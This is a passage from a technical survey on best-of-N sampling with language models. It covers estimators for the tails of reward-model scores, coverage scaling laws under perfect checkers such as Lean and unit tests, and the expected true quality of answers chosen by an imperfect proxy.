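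Older measurements suggest the same conclusion. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B, because under its theorems the result of optimization depends on whether the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, and a Q–Q plot against the exponential distribution bent downward, a sign of a lighter tail. The Pythia-based model also gave roughly normal scores to sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences had one outlier and a heavier tail than the normal distribution, and the plots were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail.

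Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama answers because random-token generators aren't used as chatbots. But each of those answers began with five random tokens, so the histogram combines scores from many prompts, while best-of-N depends on the tail of the score distribution for a single prompt.

Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly, changing tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. Best-of-N would need around e^1340 draws to find it, so high scores of this kind have no effect on the curve at any feasible N.

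### Hill, peaks over threshold and kernel densities

Statisticians have several other ways of estimating a tail, and each runs into trouble with reward scores.

The Hill estimator, from 1975, is the standard estimator for power-law tails. If scores have a Pareto tail with index a, the logarithms of scores above a high threshold exceed the threshold's logarithm by 1/a on average. To estimate 1/a, we divide each of the k highest scores by the threshold and average the logarithms of these ratios. For the ten scores above and a threshold of 2.3, the average is 0.183, which gives an index of 5.5.

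Adding 100 to every score raises the estimated index from 5.5 to more than 200, even though human comparisons can't reveal the shift. The Hill estimate depends on where zero is, and in most reward models the zero point has no meaning. The estimator also returns a positive number for every tail, light or heavy. There is reason to believe the estimate only if it stabilizes as k varies, and Kwa and colleagues found that it never did for Starling's scores on Llama's answers.

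A small k makes the estimate noisy because it uses few scores, while a large k includes scores from the body of the distribution, where the Pareto approximation is poor. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also has to choose k, but it avoids the arbitrary zero by using rewards r between 0 and 1 and measuring their distance from 1. If the probability that a reward is within x of 1 is x^c, then 1/(1 − r) has a Pareto tail with index c, and the Hill estimator applies.

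The ceiling must not come from squashing an unbounded score, however. Suppose r is a Gaussian score s passed through the sigmoid function. Then 1/(1 − r) equals 1 + e^s, whose logarithm is nearly s when s is large. The Hill estimate is therefore nearly the average amount by which scores above the threshold exceed it. For Gaussian scores, this average keeps shrinking as the threshold rises, so there is no true value of c to estimate.

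The peaks-over-threshold method makes no choice between the three domains in advance. It keeps only the amounts y by which scores exceed a threshold u, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them:

P(excess > y) = (1 + γy/β)^(−1/γ)

Here β is a scale and γ is the extreme-value index. When γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β). For any distribution in one of the three domains, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the formula. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't affect the fit.

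The shape parameter γ is hard to estimate, since ten excesses determine it only to within about 0.3. In the example, the average excess over 2.3 is 0.5, so setting γ = 0 gives β = 0.5 and a one-in-1,000 level of 4.6. If β stays at 0.5, the level rises to 6.1 with γ = 0.2 and drops to 3.8 with γ = −0.2, which is below the highest score already in the sample.

The choice of distribution family affects the forecast even when γ is not in doubt. The table compares forecasts of the expected maximum made from the same ten scores with the Gaussian algorithm and with an exponential tail with mean excess 0.5.

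| N | Gaussian tail | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The two columns agree at the size of the pool but differ by almost two points after a million more draws. We can't tell from ten scores which column to use.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid estimating γ by choosing a scale on which the tail should be exponential. They forecast the highest probability, across many different queries, that the model produces some rare output. To do this, they convert each query's probability to a score, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, and extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the maximum for n queries. They acknowledge that the fit is sensitive to chance in the evaluation set because it uses only the ten highest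 scores, and that the set may be too small to show the extreme tail.

Kernel density estimation assumes less about the overall shape. It places a small normal curve on every observed score and adds the curves together. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) chose it in *ABoN* after plotting scores for several models and finding smooth distributions with a few peaks and some skew. A common rule sets the width of each curve to the sample's standard deviation divided by the fifth root of the sample size. This works reasonably well within the range of the data. Beyond the highest observed score, the estimated tail is just the edge of the last curve or two, so a forecast at large N mostly reflects the rule that set their width.

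In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier tested several such estimators on real scores. They used 24 combinations of language model, reward model and chat dataset, with 100 prompts in each and 960 scored answers per prompt. Each method had to estimate the quantile of the highest score in a given batch, a slightly different task from forecasting a maximum. That quantile determines how much room for improvement is left.

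A normal distribution fitted to the whole batch was inaccurate for large batches. On average, only about 0.4% of the model's answers should beat the best of 240, but the normal fit estimated about 1.8%. In these datasets the upper tail was thinner than the rest of the distribution suggested, so relying on the normal fit would have led to drawing too many samples. Kernel density estimates were also too high, by about 0.5 percentage points for batches of 240. A generalized Pareto tail was less accurate than the paper's preferred estimator at every batch size tested.

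That estimator fits an exponential distribution to e^score, after dividing the scores by their typical standard deviation. The implied tail is much lighter than a Gaussian one. The maximum of e^score grows like ln N, so the best score grows like ln ln N, and going from a thousand draws to a million adds at most 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a Gaussian tail. This is a reason not to assume that one tail shape fits all reward models. It doesn't refute the Gaussian fits on AIME, because the prompts and models differ and the estimator only had to place the current best score.

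Even the best estimator was only a little more accurate than a fixed guess that ignored the scores. After correction for bias, its typical error for batches of 15 was 0.053. Always guessing 15/16, the average quantile of the best of 15, would have given an error of about 0.06.

### What no pool can rule out

Even with a better estimator, forecasts can fail because two distributions can match over the range of scores a pool is likely to contain and differ above it. In the earlier mixture, for example, one answer in 1,000 is overrated. A sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no overrated answers, and the Gaussian algorithm would then typically forecast about 3.2 for N = 1,000 and 3.9 for N = 10,000, where the true values are 5.2 and 7.5.

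Gui and colleagues work out how much damage a hidden defect can do to true quality. Imagine two reward models whose calibration curves, which give the average true quality at each quantile of the score, are the same except in the top fraction δ. Best-of-N returns an answer from that top slice with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ. In all other cases the two reward models do equally well. The difference in average true quality is therefore at most

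(range of quality) × Nδ

If a defect is confined to the top 1/10,000 of answers, a pool of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. For N up to 100, the defect can change average quality by no more than 1% of the range. The exact limit is 9.5% at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 10,000. The defect becomes serious when N is roughly as large as the pool needed to start detecting it, so it is fairly safe to measure quality for N within the pool size but not to extrapolate beyond it.

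The same bound applies to the proxy-reward curve if the scores have a limited range, but otherwise there is no bound. For example, if one answer in 10,000 has a score of 10,000, such answers add about 10 points to the expected maximum even at N = 10, and most pools would not contain one.

Gui and colleagues conclude, "Never extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool size." This is sound advice for decisions that depend on true quality, since a forecast of the score can't show where quality starts to fall.

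The shape of the score distribution is also a poor indicator that N is too large. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores did no better than chance at identifying the cases in which a smaller N would have given better answers.

The rule is stricter than budgeting requires. Forecasting to two or three times the pool size risks little, because a wrong forecast only wastes some samples. Such forecasts are also easy to test by fitting the tail to 100 scores from a pool of 1,000 and comparing the forecast with the curve from the full pool.

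### Dividing a budget among prompts

Some prompts gain more from extra samples than others. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts whose answers are correct with probability 0.95 and 0.05, and a budget of 50 samples. Splitting the samples evenly solves 1.72 of the two prompts on average. Giving each prompt ten samples first, then the remaining 30 to whichever is still unsolved, raises the average to 1.87.

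Their method does the same with continuous scores. It draws a few answers to every prompt, estimates each prompt's score distribution with a kernel density, and simulates how the expected maximum would grow with more samples. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest forecast gain. Because gains diminish with N for every distribution with a finite mean, this greedy rule is optimal if the forecasts are correct. Generation takes only two rounds, since all samples within a round can be drawn in parallel.

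Raman and colleagues tested it on 12 pairs of language and reward models, with 50 batches of prompts from the AlpacaEval dataset. It consistently beat an even split, with win rates as high as 70% on some batches, and remained competitive with even splits that had 20% more samples.

Li and colleagues suggest using their Gaussian forecasts for the same purpose. The gain from one more sample is then about σ/(N√(2 ln N)), which doesn't depend on μ. The best allocation equalizes these gains across prompts, giving each prompt a number of samples roughly proportional to its σ. The extra samples therefore go to prompts with widely spread top scores, whether their average is high or low. Because μ doesn't matter, the arbitrary zero of each prompt's scores doesn't affect the allocation either.

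### Deciding whether to draw a second batch

A chat service usually handles one prompt at a time, and its users are waiting. The method in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* draws a first batch, notes the scores and the time taken, and then decides whether a second batch is worth the cost. If the best answer so far is at quantile u, the expected improvement from N more answers is

N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1)

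With N = 40, this is 0.029 for u = 0.95 and 0.0018 for u = 0.99. A slow first batch suggests that the second will be slow too, so the method then uses a lower u.

Jacobson and colleagues simulated the policy on their stored scores and compared it with best-of-40. When only the number of samples counted, the policy reached the same average quantile with 10.1% fewer samples. A policy given the true quantile of the best score used 25.0% fewer, so errors in estimating the tail eliminated more than half of the possible reduction.

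Drawing answers one at a time and stopping at the first one above quantile t would take almost half as many draws as best-of-n to reach the same mean quantile. This takes 1/(1 − t) draws on average, and the final answer's quantile is uniform between t and 1. With n draws on average, the mean quantile is 1 − 1/(2n), compared with 1 − 1/(n+1) for best-of-n. But the user would have to wait for each draw in turn.

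The benefit of measuring latency depended heavily on the server. It was greatest when a batch's time was proportional to its size and waiting was heavily penalised. In that case the method saved 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a policy that ignored the first batch's time. When batch size had no effect on time, both policies saved almost nothing. These simulations also assumed that latency varied a great deal and that the first batch's time perfectly predicted the second's, which favours the method.

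### Searching among partial answers

Li and colleagues also use forecasts within a single prompt. Their Scaling-Law Guided search generates K beginnings of an answer, each 100 tokens long, and completes each one m times. It forecasts the best score each beginning could reach and uses the rest of the budget to complete the most promising one. At N = 1,000 they use K = 8 and m = 65, so 520 completions are used to compare the beginnings and 480 to continue the chosen one.

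The theory assumes that every beginning has a Gaussian upper tail, with σ between fixed positive limits and μ with finite variance. Under these assumptions, the search eventually does almost as well as an oracle that knows every tail in advance. The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. For N = 1,000 and m = 65, the theorem guarantees only that the search does as well as an oracle with a budget of N/2m, or seven, minus an error term.

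In a simpler model, the beginnings have normally distributed means, and the completions of each beginning have normally distributed scores. If both standard deviations are 1, Li and colleagues prove that for large enough N the search matches best-of-N with N^1.125 samples. For N = 1,000 that would be about 2,400 samples, but this N is too small for their proof to show any gain. The best of eight beginnings has a mean of about 1.41, and the best of 480 completions adds 3.02, for a total of 4.43, compared with √2 × 3.24 = 4.58 for ordinary best-of-1,000. This total leaves out the exploratory completions, which would narrow the gap.

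The experimental results look better than this. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with N = 1,000, the search raised the reported total score over best-of-N from 92.9 to 120.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 247.1 to 256.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. However, the text elsewhere reports a best-of-1,000 total of 337.9 for the larger model, not 247.1. For the smaller model, it reports 119.8 for best-of-700, which can't be on the same curve as the lower total of 92.9 for best-of-1,000. The tables contain no totals that would show which figures are correct. The search scores higher in every comparison, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

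The forecasts are also noisier than the theory suggests. With m between 20 and 65, the top 10% contains only two to seven scores. Choosing a beginning requires only a rough ranking, which may be why the method still works. In one test at N = 500, choosing by forecast gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 for choosing by average score. All these totals are sums of reward-model scores and don't count correct answers.

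### When training changes the tail

A forecast for one model may not hold after further training, even if the average score improves. The FlowGRPO result from the first section, in which the average rose while the best-of-128 score fell, comes from Wang and Ying, who compared several reinforcement-learning methods for image generators using 128 images per prompt. They defined the lift at each quantile u as the trained model's score at u minus the original model's. The trained model's advantage in expected best-of-N score is the average of this lift over u, with the usual weight N u^(N−1).

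The table shows results on GenEval2, a set of difficult prompts for images of several objects with particular properties. Guidance controls how strongly the prompt affects the image, and each trained model should be compared with the original at the same guidance setting.

| Model | Guidance | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
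| FlowGRPO | 4.5 | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 4.5 | 0.240 | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| Original | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.415 | 0.468 | 0.561 |
| AWM | 1.0 | 0.204 | 0.439 | 0.491 | 0.581 |

All four methods produce better single images than the original model, but fall behind it by N = 64. Measurements that stopped at N = 8 would have shown every trained model ahead.

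The reversal did not occur on every test. On prompts that ask for written text in the image, the trained models stayed ahead, but their lead shrank as scores approached the maximum. On a test of human preference, their lead hardly changed with N. Difficulty seems to matter. On the GenEval2 prompts with the most requirements, training barely changed the single-image score and lowered the best-of-128 score. Wang and Ying suggest that good images for such prompts are so rare that training may not preserve them.

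They propose training on a weighted sum of best-of-k scores for several values of k, instead of the average score alone. On GenEval2, the resulting model scored 0.229 for a single image and 0.700 for the best of 128, both higher than the original model's scores. But its lead shrank from 0.048 at N = 1 to 0.015 at N = 128, and on a second benchmark, ConceptMix, the lead at N = 128 was only 0.002.

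## Repeated sampling with a perfect checker

Some tasks have a checker that recognises every correct answer. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if each step follows, and a thorough set of unit tests fails any program that gives wrong results. If such a checker supplies the proxy reward, best-of-N returns a correct answer whenever the N answers include one. Its accuracy then equals coverage, which depends only on N and each problem's single-try success rate p.

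### One problem

For a single problem, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as in the earlier pass/fail case, so the failure rate (1 − p)^N falls exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect scorer, the failure rate on a single problem may fall only as a power of N.

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so only the product Np matters. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p answers and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. For p = 0.001, that is about 700 and 3,000 answers. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that coverage is at least 1 − e^(−Np) and at most Np. It also uses Np·e^(−Np) as an approximation, but this works only while Np is well below 1, because the expression peaks at 37% when Np = 1 and then falls, while coverage never falls as N grows.

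### Coverage over a whole benchmark

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five sets of problems. Two were math word problems, 128 from GSM8K (grade-school level) and 128 from the harder MATH. The others were 130 formal statements to prove in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), 140 competitive programming problems (CodeContests) and 300 real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 answers per problem, or 250 for the software issues, where each attempt is a long exchange with code-editing tools. They counted an answer to a word problem as correct if its final result matched the answer key, which an ordinary user would not have.

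| Task | Model | Coverage at small N | Coverage at large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (N = 100) | 98.44% (N = 10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (N = 1) | 57% (N = 10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (N = 1) | 7.1% (N = 10,000) |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (N = 1) | 56% (N = 250) |

The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. With the same tools and 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

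Most of the curves roughly followed the formula

−ln(coverage) ≈ A · N^(−b)

with positive constants A and b for each model and task. When coverage is close to 1, −ln(coverage) is nearly the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of N. The fit was worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departed from the formula.

The estimate of the exponent b can depend on very few problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1% of the 128 MATH problems unsolved at N = 100 and 1.56% at N = 10,000, which implies an exponent of about 0.52. But 1.56% of 128 is only two problems. With one unsolved problem at N = 10,000 the exponent would have been 0.67, and with three it would have been 0.43.

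Brown and colleagues also noticed that, with N on a logarithmic axis, coverage curves for models from the same family have nearly the same shape but are shifted sideways. The product Np may explain this, because multiplying every small p by the same factor has the same effect as multiplying N by that factor, which shifts the curve without changing its shape.

### How exponentials average to a power law

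A power law for the average failure rate seems to contradict the formula for one problem, since one might expect an average of exponentially falling rates to fall exponentially too.

Gemma-2B's average p on CodeContests was 0.0002. If every problem had that success rate, 10,000 answers per problem would have solved 86% of them. The model solved only 7.1%, or ten problems out of 140, because its successes were concentrated in a few problems. Coverage is a concave function of p, so for a given average p, differences in difficulty always lower average coverage once N exceeds 1.

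*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the average failure rate can fall as a power of N even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. After N attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/N and probably not those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N. If that share falls as a power of N, so does the average failure rate.

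Their first theorem makes this exact. If the density of p across problems behaves like C·p^(a−1) near zero, average failure approaches

C · Γ(a) · N^(−a)

The proof rests on an old identity that writes a power law as a weighted mixture of exponentials:

N^(−a) = (1/Γ(a)) ∫₀^∞ p^(a−1) e^(−Np) dp

A second theorem gives the converse. Under mild regularity conditions, a power law with exponent a implies a density proportional to p^(a−1) near zero.

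To check the exponential part, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted a curve for each of the 128 MATH problems, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The curves fell exponentially, as expected. This is a weak test if the curves come from the usual pool formula, which estimates coverage from K stored answers, s of them correct, as

1 − C(K−s, N) / C(K, N)

This formula uses only K and s, so one count determines a problem's whole curve, and the curve almost has to be exponential. But Brown and colleagues generated all attempts independently, which guarantees an exponential anyway.

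The distribution of p across problems is more informative. For the Pythia models, it has a long tail towards zero that fits a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution, which is closely related to the Beta distribution and, like it, has a density that is a power of p near zero. The fitted exponent agrees well with that of the average coverage curve. It is less clear why benchmarks have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to be interested in results that show a neat power law.

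### The Beta distribution

If p has a Beta(a, b) distribution, we can calculate average failure exactly. The density of p is

p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a+b)

Multiplying it by (1 − p)^N only replaces b with b + N in the exponent. The integral over p is therefore B(a, b+N), and average failure equals

B(a, b+N) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b+N)/Γ(a+b+N)]

For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−a), which leaves

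average failure ≈ Γ(a+b)/Γ(b) · N^(−a)

If a = 0.5 and b = 1, the average p is 1/3 and the constant is Γ(1.5)/Γ(1) = 0.886. Average failure is then about 0.089 at N = 100 and 0.0089 at N = 10,000. The earlier rough rule gives nearly the same answer at N = 100. The share of problems with p below x is √x, so 10% have p below 1/100.

Reducing failure by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many answers when a = 0.5. In general, halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many.

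Among problems still unsolved after N attempts, p has a Beta(a, b+N) distribution with mean a/(a+b+N). In the example, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 1/3 at the start to 0.5% after 100 failures. It falls because the easier problems tend to be solved first, which leaves the harder ones. For large N, each doubling of N solves about the same fraction of the remaining problems, 1 − 2^(−a), which is 29% here.

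The example may also explain why Brown and colleagues found fairly straight lines when they used −ln(coverage). Over the first three tenfold increases in N, starting at 1, the average slopes of −ln(coverage) on logarithmic axes are 0.54, 0.53 and 0.51. The slopes for the failure rate are 0.39, 0.49 and 0.50, so its power law takes longer to appear.

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had already fitted Beta distributions to the curves of Brown and colleagues. The fits gave a ≈ 0.35 and b between 2 and 20. With a = 0.35, halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many answers, and a tenfold reduction takes about 720 times as many. These ratios hold only when N is much larger than b, where the power law begins. For b = 10, the slope of the failure rate on log-log axes is about 0.18 in magnitude at N = 10 and 0.32 at N = 100.

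Levi also fitted a model with a different explanation, in which all problems have the same p but successive attempts are correlated. N attempts then count as only

1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + N^(−κ)

independent ones, where κ measures the correlation. This model matched the curves well too at large N, so a good fit to an average curve doesn't reveal its cause. For the data of Brown and colleagues, the spread of p is the better explanation, because their attempts were independent and success rates visibly differed between problems.

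### The link to the Weibull domain

The power law depends on the same kind of tail condition as the limit laws for maxima. A randomly chosen problem has a failure rate 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1 and is within x of 1 when p is below x. If the density of p is close to C·p^(a−1) near zero, the probability of this is about (C/a)·x^a for small x.

The Weibull domain's tail condition uses the ratio of the chance of landing within tx of the ceiling to the chance of landing within t of it. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' condition on small p, the constants in this ratio cancel and leave x^a, so 1 − p is in the Weibull domain with c = a. The domain is slightly wider than their condition because it also includes densities with an extra factor such as ln(1/p), which would multiply the power law for coverage by a logarithm.

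The gap between the best of N bounded scores and their ceiling shrinks as N^(−1/c), whereas average failure here shrinks as N^(−a). The exponents differ because N now counts attempts per problem, while the draws from the Weibull-type distribution are the problems themselves. The power law in average failure can't continue indefinitely on a finite benchmark. Among M problems, the largest failure rate is within about M^(−1/a) of 1, so with a = 0.5, b = 1 and M = 128, the hardest problem has a p of roughly 1/16,000. Once N is well beyond 16,000, the average follows the exponential curve of the hardest problem or two.

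### Plateaus, cutoffs and straight lines

Small changes in the distribution of p near zero can change the curve completely. The table gives average failure for five distributions.

| Success rates across problems | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1/3 | 0.017 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Beta(0.5, 1) | 0.270 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.0089 |
| 95% Beta(0.5, 1), 5% exactly zero | 0.307 | 0.134 | 0.077 | 0.058 |
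| Beta(0.5, 1) with nothing below 0.001 | 0.247 | 0.060 | 0.0045 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Uniform in ln p from 0.0001 to 1 | 0.682 | 0.438 | 0.198 | 0.024 |

If p is exactly zero for some problems, the failure rate levels off at the fraction of problems for which this is true. Levi allows for this by multiplying the coverage formula by a ceiling below 1. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so an exact zero must come from the setup. For example, Brown and colleagues capped the length of answers, and on CodeContests they also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so a correct program that was too long or needed an excluded token could never appear.

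An error in the answer key can have the same effect. One GSM8K problem asks for a gambler's average loss over three races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the key has $3. This was the only GSM8K problem for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts.

In practice, nobody can tell zero from a very small p. All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. For a single problem, 10,000 failures are compatible with a p of up to about 0.0003.

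A lower cutoff on p has the opposite effect. If p is uniform between l and u, average failure approaches

(1 − l)^(N+1) / ((u − l)(N + 1))

With l = 0 this is a power law with exponent 1, but with any positive l the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the fourth row of the table, the failure rate follows the power law only loosely up to N = 100, and falls much faster once N is well above 1/0.001 = 1,000.

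The last row has a cutoff too, but p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Coverage rises by about 24 percentage points with each tenfold increase in N between 10 and 1,000. Brown and colleagues also found that coverage grew almost linearly with the logarithm of N for Llama and Gemma models. A straight line of coverage against log N over a few powers of ten doesn't imply that failures follow a power law. In this example, the failure rate drops below one in a million by N = 100,000, while Beta(0.5, 1) would still leave 0.3% of problems unsolved.

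Real checkers also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found 34 issues in SWE-bench Lite whose tests could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct. The formulas still hold if p means the chance of passing the tests and each answer's verdict is independent of the others. Coverage then counts every problem where at least one answer passes, even if that answer is wrong.

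### Forecasting coverage from few attempts

Suppose we make ten attempts at each problem and want to predict coverage at N = 1,000. The raw success rates predict it badly. If p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, 27% of problems have no success in ten attempts. Treating their p as zero would cap the forecast at 73%, while true coverage at N = 1,000 is 97%. We need a distribution for the values of p that are too small to estimate from ten attempts.

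Schaeffer and colleagues group the observed success rates into bins and fit a scaled Beta or Kumaraswamy distribution to the bin counts. Problems with no successes go into the lowest bin, so the method counts them without assigning them a particular p. They tested it on synthetic data with a known exponent of 0.15, using 64 or 128 problems. Its relative error was about a tenth of that of a straight line fitted to −ln(coverage) on logarithmic axes, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. It also did well when the data came from a Beta distribution and the fit used a Kumaraswamy, though this is a mild test of robustness because both densities have the same form near zero.

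Several of the same researchers later found a flaw in this method. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that the binning gives too much weight to small p, so its coverage forecasts at large N are consistently too low. They replace it with a beta-binomial fit, which uses the success counts directly. If p has a Beta(a, b) distribution, the chance of s successes in n attempts is

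C(n, s) · B(a+s, b+n−s) / B(a, b)

Fitting the model means finding the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Putting those values into the formula for average failure gives the forecast. A problem with no successes in ten attempts counts as evidence that its p is small, but not that its p is zero.

The method also assigns each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Learning whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 hardly affects the forecast at N = 1,000, because the problem is almost certain to be solved either way.

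In a synthetic test with p uniform between 0 and 1, Kazdan and colleagues forecast coverage at N = 1,000 from 256 attempts spread over 64 problems. The typical error was 0.4 percentage points with equal attempts per problem and 0.2 with the adaptive rule. The corresponding errors for the binned fit were 17 and 5 points. But the conditions were ideal, because the uniform distribution is itself a Beta distribution.

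They also used Brown and colleagues' recorded attempts on MATH and CodeContests, with 10,000 attempts per problem as the ground truth. They forecast coverage for N up to 1,000 from an average of fewer than 100 attempts per problem. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

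The comparison is somewhat unfair to regression, because the regression that Kazdan and colleagues write down fits a power law to coverage itself. They report that regression often predicted coverage above 1, and they reduced those predictions to 1. Brown and colleagues' formula applies the power law to −ln(coverage), so its predictions can never exceed 1, and it might have done better.

Both versions of regression have a more basic weakness. Suppose failure is the sum of two power laws, a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. A line fitted at small N follows the first term, but the second dominates at large N. For instance, if failure is 0.9/N + 0.05/N^0.2, the first term makes up about three quarters of it at N = 10 but only 1% at N = 10,000.

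A Beta distribution can't represent every benchmark either. Kazdan and colleagues consider one where half the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half have p = 0, so coverage levels off at 1/2, whereas under any Beta distribution it would approach 1. With equal attempts per problem, the forecasts for N = 1,000 were too high because the fit couldn't separate impossible problems from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems greatly reduced the error. The researchers also tried adding a separate group of problems with p = 0 to the distribution.

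Even 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure success rates much below 0.0001, so these tests don't show how well the method would predict coverage at N = 1,000,000. As with reward scores, that prediction depends on a part of the tail that the data don't cover.

We also shouldn't expect an exponent to carry over from one model to the next. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies this in a linear regression model simple enough to solve exactly. Each test case has its own level of noise, and an attempt succeeds if the prediction and a noisy target agree within a fixed tolerance. Attempts on very noisy cases rarely succeed, so these cases represent hard problems. Once training has removed the predictor's systematic error, average failure again falls as a power of the number of attempts. Before that, the remaining error makes some cases harder, so the scaling depends on training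 as well as on the cases. The result supports the mechanism, but in a model far simpler than a language model.

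## True quality of the answer the proxy picks

With a perfect checker, the accuracy of the chosen answer equals coverage. Most scorers are imperfect, so the answer with the highest proxy reward may not be the best of the N, or even a good one. Statisticians call a second measurement paired with an order statistic its concomitant. If a college admits the applicant with the highest entrance-test score, that student's final exam mark is the concomitant of the top score. In best-of-N, the true quality of the chosen answer is the concomitant of the highest proxy reward. *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics* (Yang, 1977) derives the exact and large-sample distributions of concomitants and applies them to predicting the results of a round-robin tournament.

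### Gaussian scores and Gaussian quality

Suppose that the proxy reward and true quality of the answers to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. We can then write the quality of an answer as

R = μ + ρσZ + ε

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of quality, and Z is how many standard deviations the answer's score is above the mean score. The remainder ε is independent of the score and has mean zero and variance σ²(1 − ρ²).

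Best-of-N chooses by Z alone, so ε still averages zero among chosen answers. The chosen Z is the largest of N standard normal draws, with mean E(N). Therefore

expected quality = μ + ρσ E(N)

The variance of the chosen answer's quality is σ²(1 − ρ²) plus ρ²σ² times the variance of the largest Z. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states both formulas and credits them to David and Galambos.

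With ρ = 0.5, quality improves half as much as it would under a perfect judge. At N = 1,000, the gain is 1.62σ instead of 3.24σ. The chosen answer's quality still varies almost as much as a random answer's, with a standard deviation of 0.88σ at N = 1,000, because selection doesn't reduce the variance of ε. About 20% of the answers chosen at N = 10 are worse than the model's average answer, and about 3% are at N = 1,000.

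The formula requires ρ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recommends estimating it with the ordinary sample correlation, computed from samples of the original model for which both rewards are known. With 100 labelled answers and a true ρ of 0.5, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.075, which makes the forecast for N = 1,000 uncertain by 0.24σ. The answers should all be for the same prompt, because in a mixture of prompts a scorer can achieve a high correlation just by giving higher scores on easy prompts, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

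### The cost of an imperfect scorer

We can also express the loss in samples. Let n be the number of answers from which a perfect judge would get the same expected quality as the proxy gets from N. Then E(n) = ρE(N). Replacing E(N) with its leading term √(2 ln N) gives ln n = ρ² ln N, or

n = N^(ρ²)

For ρ = 0.5, this rule reduces 10,000 answers to an effective 10. The exact Gaussian values give a smaller reduction. The table gives quality gains in units of σ.

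| N | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | n from the rule | n from exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 10 | 23 |

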